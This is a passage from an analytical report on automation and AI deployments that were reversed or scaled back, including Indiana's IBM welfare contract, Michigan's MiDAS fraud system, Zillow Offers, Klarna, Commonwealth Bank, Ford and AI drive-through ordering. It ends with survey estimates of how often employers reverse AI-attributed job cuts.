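The people who lost their benefits at renewal tended to be poorer, less educated and more often disabled than those who kept them. Among new applicants, however, the less needy were more likely to drop out. Medicaid enrolment in the 59 counties was still 2% lower four years after the state abandoned the system.

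### The hybrid system and the courts

Indiana's leaders praised the project for more than a year. In December 2008 Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it". Three months later Roob's successor, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems. That spring, while IBM was still in charge, the state was already bringing staff back. It hired 48 eligibility workers for local offices in an effort to save the project, according to the Indiana Court of Appeals in its 2018 ruling on damages. *ARRA Review of FSSA SNAP Program* (Thomas and Hartman, 2009) describes 48 temporary posts that the state created with federal stimulus money to improve accuracy, and these workers probably filled them.

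In September 2009 the state partly reversed course and announced a hybrid system. Local offices went back to deciding who was eligible, and clients could more easily meet staff in person. The state kept remote applications and most of IBM's subcontractors, but ended its contract with IBM in December. One of the state's planners testified that Indiana had to go through the first system to get to the second.

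The hybrid seems to have worked better, though the official evidence for this is poor. Indiana's payment error rate for food stamps fell from 7.13% to 2.60% in a year, one of the biggest improvements in the country according to *FY 2010 SNAP High Performance Bonuses* (2011). State officials credited the hybrid, as WFPL's *Indiana rewarded for reducing food stamp errors* notes. But Texas and Illinois improved by about as much in the same year. Payment errors had also hardly risen under IBM, so the fall doesn't show that caseworkers had fixed the problems IBM caused.

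Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. The trial judge found that IBM had not seriously broken the contract, given the benefits the state had received. The Indiana Supreme Court disagreed in 2016 and held that IBM's repeated failures, many of them delays, added up to a material breach. The court's second ruling, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), left IBM owing $78.2 million, net of what the state owed IBM. The state had paid IBM $437 million in fees.

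These rulings settle who broke the contract but leave open why the system failed. IBM blamed the recession, floods in 2008 and a new state health plan that attracted far more applicants than the state had predicted. The court set all three aside because the contract had procedures for such events. IBM hadn't used them for the recession or the floods, and the state had already paid it extra for the health plan. But these events could still have overloaded the call centres, however the contract dealt with them. IBM also argued that the real problem was the state's decision to cut back on in-person meetings. The court answered that IBM would presumably not have signed if it had thought the plan unworkable, which suggests that both parties were overconfident.

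The contract made errors more likely because it gave IBM a stronger financial reason to work quickly than to make correct decisions. It contained accuracy standards stricter than the ones already in use, but they applied only once every county had the new system, which never happened. The timeliness standards applied earlier, and IBM paid damages for missing them. Eubanks writes that the contract measured how fast the call centres responded and not whether decisions were correct, which is almost right but leaves out the accuracy standards.

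Cost-cutting also played a part. IBM's lawyer said the company's costs in the early years were well above the roughly $10 million a month it was receiving, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract*. The Court of Appeals described the local offices as understaffed. Justice Slaughter, who dissented in part in 2019, called the hybrid a different and more expensive system that needed extra people and space. Perhaps the original plan would have worked with more money, but the budget was tight partly because the state and IBM had underestimated how many people the work would need.

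Indiana meets all four parts of the test for misjudged capability. Its leaders promised faster and more accurate decisions, they relied on that promise when they broke up the caseloads, approvals slowed down, and caseworkers took back the decisions. It was also premature automation, since the state expanded the system after the first 12 counties had shown that it was failing. However, the state mainly misjudged a way of organising people. Davis calls the failure "almost entirely organizational" and describes the software as little more than a website with a standard database.

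### Michigan automates the accusation

From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided cases of suspected unemployment fraud without human backup, and it also re-examined claims from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and from state and federal agencies. It treated a conflict as a sign of fraud and sent the claimant a notice. PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* reports that the data were incomplete, the program didn't distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, and the notices led people to admit to fraud without realising it. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated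 Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Many of the conflicts came from averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,000 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is about $385 a week, so she appears to have earned money in weeks when she reported no earnings. A clerk could clear this up by asking the employer which dates she worked. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives quarterly wage averaging as a reason for 72% of the findings the agency had overturned in one group of cases.

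The agency began to review the computer's decisions after federal officials raised concerns. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency looked at 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. This is the share of reviewed accusations that were false, which is the figure that matters for a finding of fraud. As with the fault detector that mostly raises false alarms, it doesn't mean that MiDAS was wrong about 93% of everyone who claimed benefits.

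The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5%. Staff involvement may have halved the error rate, or staff may have handled the stronger cases, but errors were still common.

By August 2017, Michigan had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Some people may have had more than one case. Many reports give a lower figure of about 20,000 people falsely accused, which covers only the decisions the computer made alone.

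The state demanded repayments of as much as $187,000 and collected them from wages, bank accounts and tax refunds. PBS links the financial stress to evictions, bankruptcies and even suicide. Theresa Martin, a claimant whom the agency later cleared, told Northern Express that she had received a bill for almost $9,000. The $20.8 million in refunds averages only about $470 per reversed case, presumably because many people had not yet paid much. That figure doesn't measure the harm to someone who had already lost a home.

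In August 2015 the agency transferred the decisions from the computer to trained staff, over a year before Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% figure. In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make its new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Compensation took longer. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* notes that people who lost money before September 2012 might have missed the legal deadline to reclaim it. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages over the false findings, and the state settled that case for $20 million.

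Some critics doubt that Michigan misjudged anything. On their view, MiDAS did roughly what officials wanted. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, accused the state of "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless", in a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The share of jobless people in Michigan who qualify for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who exposed the false accusations and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that such a low rate "was baked into the system".

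The falling share is not strong evidence for that, because Michigan had tightened its eligibility laws two years before MiDAS started. But the rival explanation is hard to rule out. Officials implied that they thought the program could recognise fraud when they gave it the final decision, though officials who cared little about false accusations would have done the same. The shortfall and the return of human decisions are well documented, but the first part of the test remains open because there is no record of what officials believed about the program's accuracy.

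Michigan's automation was premature. If 93% of the findings were wrong, a clerk who checked ten of them by hand could have expected to find about nine errors. Either nobody did such a check before the state removed the staff, or nobody acted on the result.

### Zillow buys too many houses at too high a price

Zillow misjudged home prices and lost its own money. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. This kind of buyer forecasts what a home will sell for in a few months, subtracts its costs and a profit margin, and offers the rest.

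In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, according to Michigan Public (2021). *Zillow Flames Out of iBuying, Cites 'Unpredictability'* (Williams, 2021) puts the quarter's loss at $381 million, probably because that figure also includes the cost of running the business. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced it would close Zillow Offers. It cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs.

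Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. Forecasting errors can cause an overall loss, instead of evening out across purchases, because owners choose which offers to accept and are more likely to accept one that is too high. They often know things about their home that a forecast leaves out, such as a damp basement or what a neighbour's house just sold for.

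Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and its owner would take $380,000 for a quick sale. The buyer's forecast is equally likely to be $360,000, $400,000 or $440,000, so it is right on average. The buyer always offers $20,000 less than the forecast to leave room for profit, so the offer is $340,000, $380,000 or $420,000. The owner refuses the lowest offer and accepts either of the others. The buyer makes $20,000 if it offers $380,000 but loses $20,000 if it offers $420,000, so it makes no profit on average.

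If the forecast misses by $60,000 in either direction instead of $40,000, it is still right on average, but the offers become $320,000, $380,000 and $440,000. The owner again refuses the lowest, so the buyer gains $20,000 or loses $40,000, an average loss of $10,000 per purchase. The forecasts that are too low don't make up for the ones that are too high, because nobody sells at the low prices. Economists call this adverse selection. A company that tests its forecasts on all homes will therefore overestimate how well they will do on the homes it buys.

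An error about the whole market is worse. If prices across a city rise more slowly than forecast, nearly every offer is too high and more owners accept, so the company buys the most homes when its forecast is most wrong. Zillow fit this pattern, buying more than three homes for every one it sold. Its public figures don't show how much of the loss came from the market and how much from misjudging individual homes.

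Other causes probably contributed. When Zillow paused its purchases in October, it blamed a renovation backlog and limits on its capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). A shortage of builders would also explain why it sold so few homes, and delays make forecasting harder because the forecast has to reach further into the future. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* cites the amount of capital the business needed as another cause, and reports that revenue from Zillow Offers had grown by 531% in a year. A company that deliberately overpaid to grow would have had similar losses, and its chief executive would still have had reason to blame unpredictable prices.

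Even so, there is good evidence that Zillow misjudged how accurate its forecasts were. Barton had promised in 2019 to prove doubters of the business wrong, the company had bought thousands of homes based on its forecasts, and he admitted that their errors were larger than he had expected. But Zillow stopped buying homes instead of handing the buying back to human valuers, so this was an abandonment and not a reversal.

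### Who paid for the errors?

Zillow's shareholders lost money on its overpriced offers and employees lost their jobs, while the owners who accepted those offers gained. In Indiana and Michigan, the errors harmed people who had applied for help because they were short of money and who would struggle to contest a decision.

The errors also affected the deployers' budgets in opposite ways. Zillow lost money on each bad purchase and closed the business about two weeks after it paused buying. Indiana paid no benefits to the families it wrongly refused, and the workers Michigan wrongly accused owed the state penalties. Neither state would have seen these errors as losses in its accounts, at least until federal agencies or courts stepped in.

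Indiana adopted the hybrid plan just under two years after starting in its first 12 counties, even though the problems had been obvious from the start. Federal officials had complained about slow food-stamp decisions in 2008 and about Medicaid in 2009. Michigan let MiDAS decide cases without human review for 22 months, then needed another two years to review the old cases. Michigan's $20 million settlement came nine years after the first automatic findings.

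## What do the recent reversals at Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, Ford and drive-throughs show?

Michigan took 22 months to put staff back in charge of fraud findings. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew a set of job cuts attributed to AI less than four weeks after confirming them. A quick reversal limits the harm but leaves less evidence of what the system could do. The best-known recent cases include the payments company Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, the carmaker Ford and the fast-food chains McDonald's and Taco Bell, and the evidence is usually weakest on how well the AI performed.

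### Klarna

Klarna, which lets online shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its new AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it didn't replace people who left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000, largely through AI, according to Finextra.

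"Equivalent agents" measure workload by dividing the number of chats by the number one full-time person would handle. Divided among 700 people, 2.3 million chats come to about 3,300 each, or one every three minutes of a 160-hour working month. Klarna said solving a customer's problem used to take 11 minutes, so a person would have to handle about four chats at once to keep up that pace. A different assumption about how many chats a person can handle at once would give a very different number of agents.

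Counting chats also overstates the assistant's share of the work if it handles the easy ones. Suppose two-thirds of chats take an agent five minutes and the rest take twenty. An assistant that handles all the short ones handles two-thirds of the chats but does only one-third of the work.

The 700 figure is also not a count of people Klarna dismissed. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outsourcing firms, so when the assistant took over chats, it mainly needed fewer hours from those firms. They then had to find the agents other work or let them go. The fall from 5,000 to 3,800 refers separately to Klarna's own payroll. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had laid off service staff with institutional knowledge. A company can lose that knowledge just as easily when those staff work for a contractor, but the loss won't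 appear in its own headcount.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began testing a group of remote customer-service workers under what he called an "Uber-type" arrangement. He also argued that, for the sake of the brand, customers should always be able to reach a person. That would be a reason to hire people even if the assistant's answers were perfect.

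Leggett said that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. But Klarna had reported no drop in satisfaction in the first quarter of 2025, and later that year it described satisfaction with the assistant as "on-par" with that for human agents.

Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide a bad result for a minority. Suppose customers rate human agents 4.4 out of 5 on every kind of question, but rate the assistant 4.5 on simple questions, which are 90% of the total, and 3.5 on hard ones. The assistant's average is also 4.4, although one customer in ten gets much worse service. Klarna would need to publish ratings by type of question to settle the matter.

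In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up 22% from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Klarna's active users had grown by 32% in twelve months, so the assistant may have been answering more customers without taking over any new kinds of work. In May a Klarna spokesperson had told Customer Experience Dive that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. But the spokesperson may have been repeating the launch figures, because the claimed improvements in speed and repeat inquiries hadn't changed either.

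The $60 million saving is relative to what Klarna thinks it would have spent without the assistant. Its actual spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, though spending per active user fell by about 10%. The assistant probably caused some of that fall, but growing companies often spend less per customer anyway.

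Klarna reasonably rejects the word "reversal". It never switched the assistant off, the assistant's workload grew, and the new human agents supplemented it. The company also seems to want AI to do more. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release from November, announces a waiting list for a personal assistant that shops for customers and handles their returns.

Even so, this was a partial reversal, because Klarna went back to recruiting people for work it had been trying to automate. The evidence that it misjudged the assistant's capability is mixed. Siemiatkowski had made a prior claim and planned his staffing around it, but the evidence of a shortfall comes from his own word and from complaints, and the company's published satisfaction figures show none. His admission that quality fell because the company had put cost first also fits both of the ways researchers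 have classified the case. Most likely, Klarna was roughly right about what the assistant could do with simple questions and gave too little attention to the rest.

Leggett warned that customers who get poor service eventually leave, but there is no sign so far that they are leaving in large numbers. Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active users in the third quarter of 2026, 8 million more than a year earlier. Growth had slowed from 32% to 7%, but many things affect growth, and most shoppers probably choose a way to pay without thinking about customer service.

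### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, started using an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. Reuters (2025) reported that in late July the bank confirmed it was cutting 45 jobs as part of a shift towards AI. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

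The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, said in *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank had given no evidence for the 2,000 calls and wouldn't explain how it had chosen the 45 roles. Members reported that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

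In August the bank reversed the job cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the roles were not redundant, and that it had apologised. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* is more specific, saying managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

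The bank's claim about the bot may still have been true. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day. Over a five-day week that is 250,000 calls, so 2,000 fewer is a drop of less than 1%. A 1% rise in calls for any other reason would hide that drop in the total. To measure the bot's effect, the bank would have had to compare calls with and without it, for example by switching it on for only some callers.

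But even if the bot did save 2,000 calls a week, that is weak support for cutting 45 posts, because it is only 44 calls a week per post, or about nine a day. An employee who answered only nine calls a day would spend most of an hour on each.

The bank's need for at least one of the 45 had little to do with the number of phone calls. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years, had spent the past few years writing scripts for its "Bumblebee" chatbot and testing its answers, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*. She had expected to move to another role when that work was finished.

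This is therefore a poor example of AI failing at its job. Nobody has published figures on how often the bot misunderstood or misrouted callers, and the bank didn't switch it off. The bank seems to have misjudged how much work would be left for people once the bot was running. It also acted hastily, confirming the cuts when the bot had been live for eight weeks at most, too short a time to tell a lasting fall in calls from an ordinary quiet spell.

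The Finance Sector Union suspects that AI was largely a cover for saving money. It said the 45 posts were half of the 90 the bank was cutting, and that the others included staff who answered customers' online messages, work the bank was also hiring people in India to do. Offshoring may well explain the cuts to those messaging posts. It is a less convincing explanation for the 45, because the bank had installed a voice bot and given a figure for its effect.

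Before the reversal, workers spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. Sullivan told the annual meeting that some of the jobs the bank offered back were not the ones people had lost. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake."

The bank has since given AI more of its customer service. Its new platform, built with Microsoft, handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message. The bank told Tarre that in May 2026 about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the bank counts customers who give up. The platform follows a fixed procedure for regulated matters such as fraud disputes, and it transfers customers who seem vulnerable to a person,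 with a summary of the conversation.

Job cuts have continued too. *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the union had counted more than 1,000 that year by September 2026. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. It attributed the latest round to "structural and operational" changes, a more cautious explanation than a claim about call numbers, which a union could challenge. It has also started a $90 million retraining programme, and Commonwealth Bank (2026) says more than 30,000 employees have had training in AI.

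In November a parliamentary committee called in the heads of Australia's four biggest banks to explain their job cuts. Its chair, Ed Husic, questioned whether directors' insurance would cover boards that bring in AI without thinking through the consequences, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

### Ford

In June 2026 Ford told reporters that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to fix its quality problems. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. The story spread as one of people replacing AI. TTNews, for example, ran the headline *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*.

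The article under that headline is about veteran engineers. They run compulsory meetings where they go through designs and look for ways a part could fail before it reaches the factory, whereas inspectors check parts or cars that already exist. The engineers also train younger staff and reprogram Ford's AI tools.

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president in charge of hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could give AI its design requirements and get a high-quality product. Requirements describe what a part has to do, but an engineer who has worked on several generations of a car also remembers how similar parts failed. For example, a hose might meet its heat and pressure requirements and still wear through because it rubs against a bracket. If nobody wrote that down after the last failure, a tool that works from the written requirements can't account for it.

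None of these accounts shows that AI had replaced the 350 engineers. Many were former Ford employees, but TTNews doesn't say why they had left. Others came from suppliers, so they hadn't lost jobs at Ford. Bussewitz writes that Ford "hired or promoted" the engineers, so some were already on staff. Poon said that Ford hadn't paid enough attention to its most experienced people, but that doesn't mean it had dismissed any of them.

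Ford also kept its AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary smartphones to photograph hose and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator if one looks wrong. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants. They do the kind of work an inspector does, and Ford is happy with them. The company seems to have overestimated AI's ability to anticipate design faults, but to have found it useful for spotting faults in finished connections.

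Ford is therefore a good example of recalibration but a doubtful one of reversal. Its executives held a belief about AI, relied on it to some extent, were disappointed and changed how they worked. But they mostly repaired the system by adding people to it. To call this premature automation, we would need evidence that Ford took people off quality work because it trusted the AI, and there is no record of that.

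The evidence that the change worked is encouraging but incomplete. The research firm JD Power surveys new owners about problems in their first 90 days with a car. In the 2026 survey, Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, the fewest of any mass-market brand (JD Power, 2026). A year earlier it ranked tenth and was worse than the industry average of 192, so it must have improved by more than 40. The industry average improved by 17, to 175, so the general trend accounts for only part of Ford's gain.

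The survey also counts many things that have little to do with whether a part fails. Cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement, as carmakers had made them easier to reach and able to hold more sizes of cup. And 90 days is too short to reveal slow wear, the kind of fault an experienced engineer might be best at predicting.

Recalls are a better measure of serious defects, and Ford's recall record is still bad. By mid-2024 recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year, and in July 2025 it broke the record for the most recalls by any carmaker in a single year. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator and expects them to fall, though he wouldn't say when. He is right that many recalled cars left the factory before the new engineers could have affected them. The recalls are also poor evidence against the AI, because some of those cars may have been built before Ford relied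 on it.

### Ordering at the drive-through

A drive-through order is harder to automate than it looks. It is short and comes from a fixed menu, but the microphone also picks up engines and passengers, and customers change their minds halfway through or ask for a burger without the onions. A worker deals with all of this and usually packs food at the same time.

McDonald's began testing an automated order-taker with IBM in 2021. It ended the test in 2024, when the system was in more than 100 American restaurants, and crews went back to taking all the orders. The system had problems with accuracy, and its mistakes had spread widely online, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026). This was hardly premature automation, because McDonald's had tried the system in only about 1% of its American restaurants and stopped after finding that it didn't work well enough.

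By August 2025, Taco Bell had voice AI in more than 500 restaurants, and the system had taken about two million orders. Customers had also found ways to defeat it. In one widely shared video, a man ordered 18,000 cups of water to reach a human. Dane Mathews, the chain's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that he had mixed feelings about the results and that people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. Taco Bell was reconsidering where to use the system rather than withdrawing it.

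Simple arithmetic explains Mathews's point about busy restaurants. Suppose a car arrives every 60 seconds, the AI takes 50 seconds per order, and a worker has to spend another 60 seconds fixing one order in five. The average order then takes 62 seconds, so cars arrive faster than they leave and the queue keeps growing. At a quiet restaurant with a car every three minutes, the same system would cause hardly any delay. If a better system needed help with only one order in ten, the average would fall to 56 seconds and the busy restaurant could use it too.

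McDonald's is trying AI drive-through ordering again. By June 2026, its US pilot with Google had handled more than a million transactions, according to ynet's *אחרי הכישלון עם IBM* (2026). The system recognises regular customers' usual orders and warns managers when a rush is likely. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the company will introduce the system, ArchIQ, across its restaurants, starting in the United States in 2027. ArchIQ will also track stock and weigh each bag before it leaves the window.

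Checkers & Rally's, a smaller American burger company, is further along. AI takes 1.1 million of its drive-through orders a month, and the number that need help from the crew has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). How much this matters depends on the starting rate. If the crew used to step in on 20% of orders and now step in on 10%, they still do so 110,000 times a month, and someone always has to listen. If the rate fell from 4% to 2%, the crew could do other work most of the time.

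### Wrong for the job, or only early?

A system is wrong for a job if better versions would also fail, perhaps because customers want a person or because nobody has recorded what the worker knows. If a later version succeeds at the same job, the original system was only early. The deployer overestimated the system in both cases, so a later success does not justify the original decision. But the distinction affects what the deployer should do next, because retrying a task makes sense when the technology was the only obstacle.

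Drive-through ordering is the best evidence that deployers were only early. When McDonald's began its test with IBM, chatbots built on large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) were not yet in general use. Five years later, the company is preparing to give the same task to a newer system in far more restaurants. The improvement at Checkers & Rally's took less than a year. Commonwealth Bank also said that better models alone raised the capability of a new version of its chatbot by 20 percentage points, according to iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities*.

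These figures come from companies that have invested in the systems and are still using them. A chain would have little reason to announce that its crew had to step in as often in December as in January. McDonald's plans for 2027 show only that it is confident, as it presumably was when it started working with IBM. Still, it has already failed publicly at this task, so it has more reason than most to check the new system carefully before expanding it.

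Besides using better models, McDonald's and Commonwealth Bank have designed the work around the AI on the assumption that things will sometimes go wrong. McDonald's will weigh the bags, and Commonwealth Bank's new platform routinely hands certain customers to people. Weighing a bag would reveal that the kitchen forgot a burger, but not that the assistant misheard the order, because the bag would match the mistaken order.

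Commonwealth Bank cut too many jobs in 2025 because it misread how many calls were coming in, and a flawless voice bot would not have prevented that mistake. A better bot might even have made the mistake more tempting by making the claimed savings look larger.

Some of Klarna's retreat is also hard to explain as automating too early. Siemiatkowski promised customers a human whenever they want one, and a more capable assistant wouldn't stop them wanting that option, although fewer might use it. If Klarna had only deployed the assistant too early, the assistant's share of the work should have risen as models improved. Klarna's figures up to late 2025 don't show a rise, but they are too coarse to rule one out, and they are now a year old.

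Ford's case is harder to classify. Its tools failed partly because they lacked the knowledge of experienced engineers, which even a more capable model could not have guessed from the design requirements alone. But Ford is now using those engineers to improve the tools. If they succeed, AI may later be able to do more of this work, and Ford may need fewer veterans to supervise it. Sullivan's experience at Commonwealth Bank shows the risk to them, because she taught a chatbot how to answer customers and lost her job when she had finished. A company's return to human workers can be temporary even when its praise for them is sincere.

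On balance, that the companies were only early is the better explanation for food orders, and probably for a growing share of routine questions to banks and payment companies. It is less persuasive when a customer is distressed or wants a person to take responsibility. Commonwealth Bank has a strong financial reason to automate those conversations, but still chose to give them to people in 2026.

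How much harm a mistake does also matters. A restaurant can replace a wrong burger in a minute, so it can use a system that errs fairly often and improve it over time. A bank that mishandles a fraud dispute may not find out for weeks, and by then the customer has lost money. An improvement that makes a model good enough for one deployer can therefore still leave it far short of what another needs.

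McDonald's ended its drive-through test with IBM in 2024 but kept looking for a way to automate orders. Its next system had handled more than a million transactions before the company announced a wide rollout. A rival that took the failed test as proof that AI can't run a drive-through would now risk underestimating the technology.

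## How often are AI-related job cuts reversed?

Nobody knows how often employers reverse AI-attributed job cuts. Famous examples such as Klarna and Ford don't show how common reversals are, and there is no reliable national count because employers usually make these cuts as part of a wider restructuring (The Washington Times, 2026). The most usable estimate comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when employers hire. It estimates that about a third of the employers that cut jobs because of AI have since restored some of them.

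### How many jobs have employers cut because of AI?

The usual source for the number of cuts is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 71,825 since 2023, when the firm began tracking AI as a reason. Employers attributed another 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, which roughly tripled the running total and made up 21% of all the cuts they announced in that period, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

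Announced job cuts are plans that employers may not have carried out yet. In November, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), so many of the people affected are presumably still at work. The count of announced cuts is also very uneven, with employers citing AI for fewer than 9,000 from August to October and then for 20,992 in November alone. AI can't have improved that much in a month, so a few large announcements probably account for most of the jump.

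Challenger's count also misses most layoffs. It recorded about 1.2 million job cuts of all kinds in 2025. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, an analysis for the polling company Gallup (James and Pendell, 2026), cites official statistics showing 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026 alone. That pace would produce almost 23 million in a year, so Challenger counts roughly one in twenty.

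Surveys of managers measure shares of employers, not numbers of jobs. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. More than half had kept staffing stable while serving more customers.

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, got a higher figure of 39% that spring. It paid the research company Vitreous World to survey 1,163 senior leaders in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). The two results are compatible because Orgvue's respondents, who worked for medium-sized and large organisations, could count redundancies anywhere in them, whereas Gartner asked only about service staff.

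### What employers say about restoring posts

Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 American hiring managers, which the company designed and an independent research firm carried out in April 2026. Robert Half has reported the survey's best-known result in two ways with different meanings. Its *Navigating the AI era* says that 3 in 10 of those who cut jobs after adopting AI have added them back. Its *The AI hiring paradox* says that 3 in 10 employers have cut jobs and added them back, which sounds like a share of all employers.

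Robert Half's figure of 3 in 10 must refer to employers that cut posts because of AI, not to all employers. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, cites Robert Half's more exact finding that 32% of hiring managers whose organisations had cut posts because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. At that rate, 3 in 10 of all employers could have reversed such cuts only if more than nine in ten had made them. Gartner and Orgvue put the share of employers making such cuts at 20% and 39%. If either figure held for Robert Half's employers, between 6% and 12% of them would have cut posts because of AI and restored some.

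In the 32% figure, an employer that cut 200 posts and restored one counts the same as an employer that restored them all. Hiring managers are also a biased sample, because a company that has stopped hiring needs fewer of them. Two-thirds of the managers in the April survey planned to increase permanent hiring in the second half of the year.

A restored job also doesn't prove that the AI fell short. Among the American managers who had reinstated jobs, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, but 39% cited increased business demand.

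Robert Half ran a similar survey of 1,365 hiring managers in Canada and found that 34% of employers that had cut jobs during early AI adoption had reinstated them. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* lists eight reasons for the reinstatements, each chosen by 33% to 38% of these employers. The percentages add up to 289%, so the average employer chose about three reasons. Rising demand tied for first place with an unexpected need for human checking. The answers are too even to show which reason mattered most, or how many employers would have rehired for growth alone.

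Careerminds, a workforce development firm, reported much more rehiring. It surveyed 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026, according to CareerMetrics' *AI Layoffs Are Backfiring* (2026). Tilo's *AI rebounding will cost more* (2026) reports that, of the organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% for more than half. The combined share, 68%, is about twice the share that had restored any roles in Robert Half's surveys.

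Careerminds' bands also allow a rough estimate of the share of cut jobs, rather than employers, affected by rehiring. Suppose every organisation cut the same number of roles. If each group were at the bottom of its band, with the first refilling a quarter of its roles, the second half, and everyone else none, 26% of the cut roles would have been refilled. If each group were at the top, the share would be 60%. But organisations cut different numbers of roles, and if those with the biggest cuts rehired the least, the true share could be well below 26%.

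It isn't clear why Careerminds and Robert Half disagree so much. Human-resources staff can usually see rehiring across a whole company, while a hiring manager may know only one department. People whose employer had rehired may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

### Regrets and stalled projects

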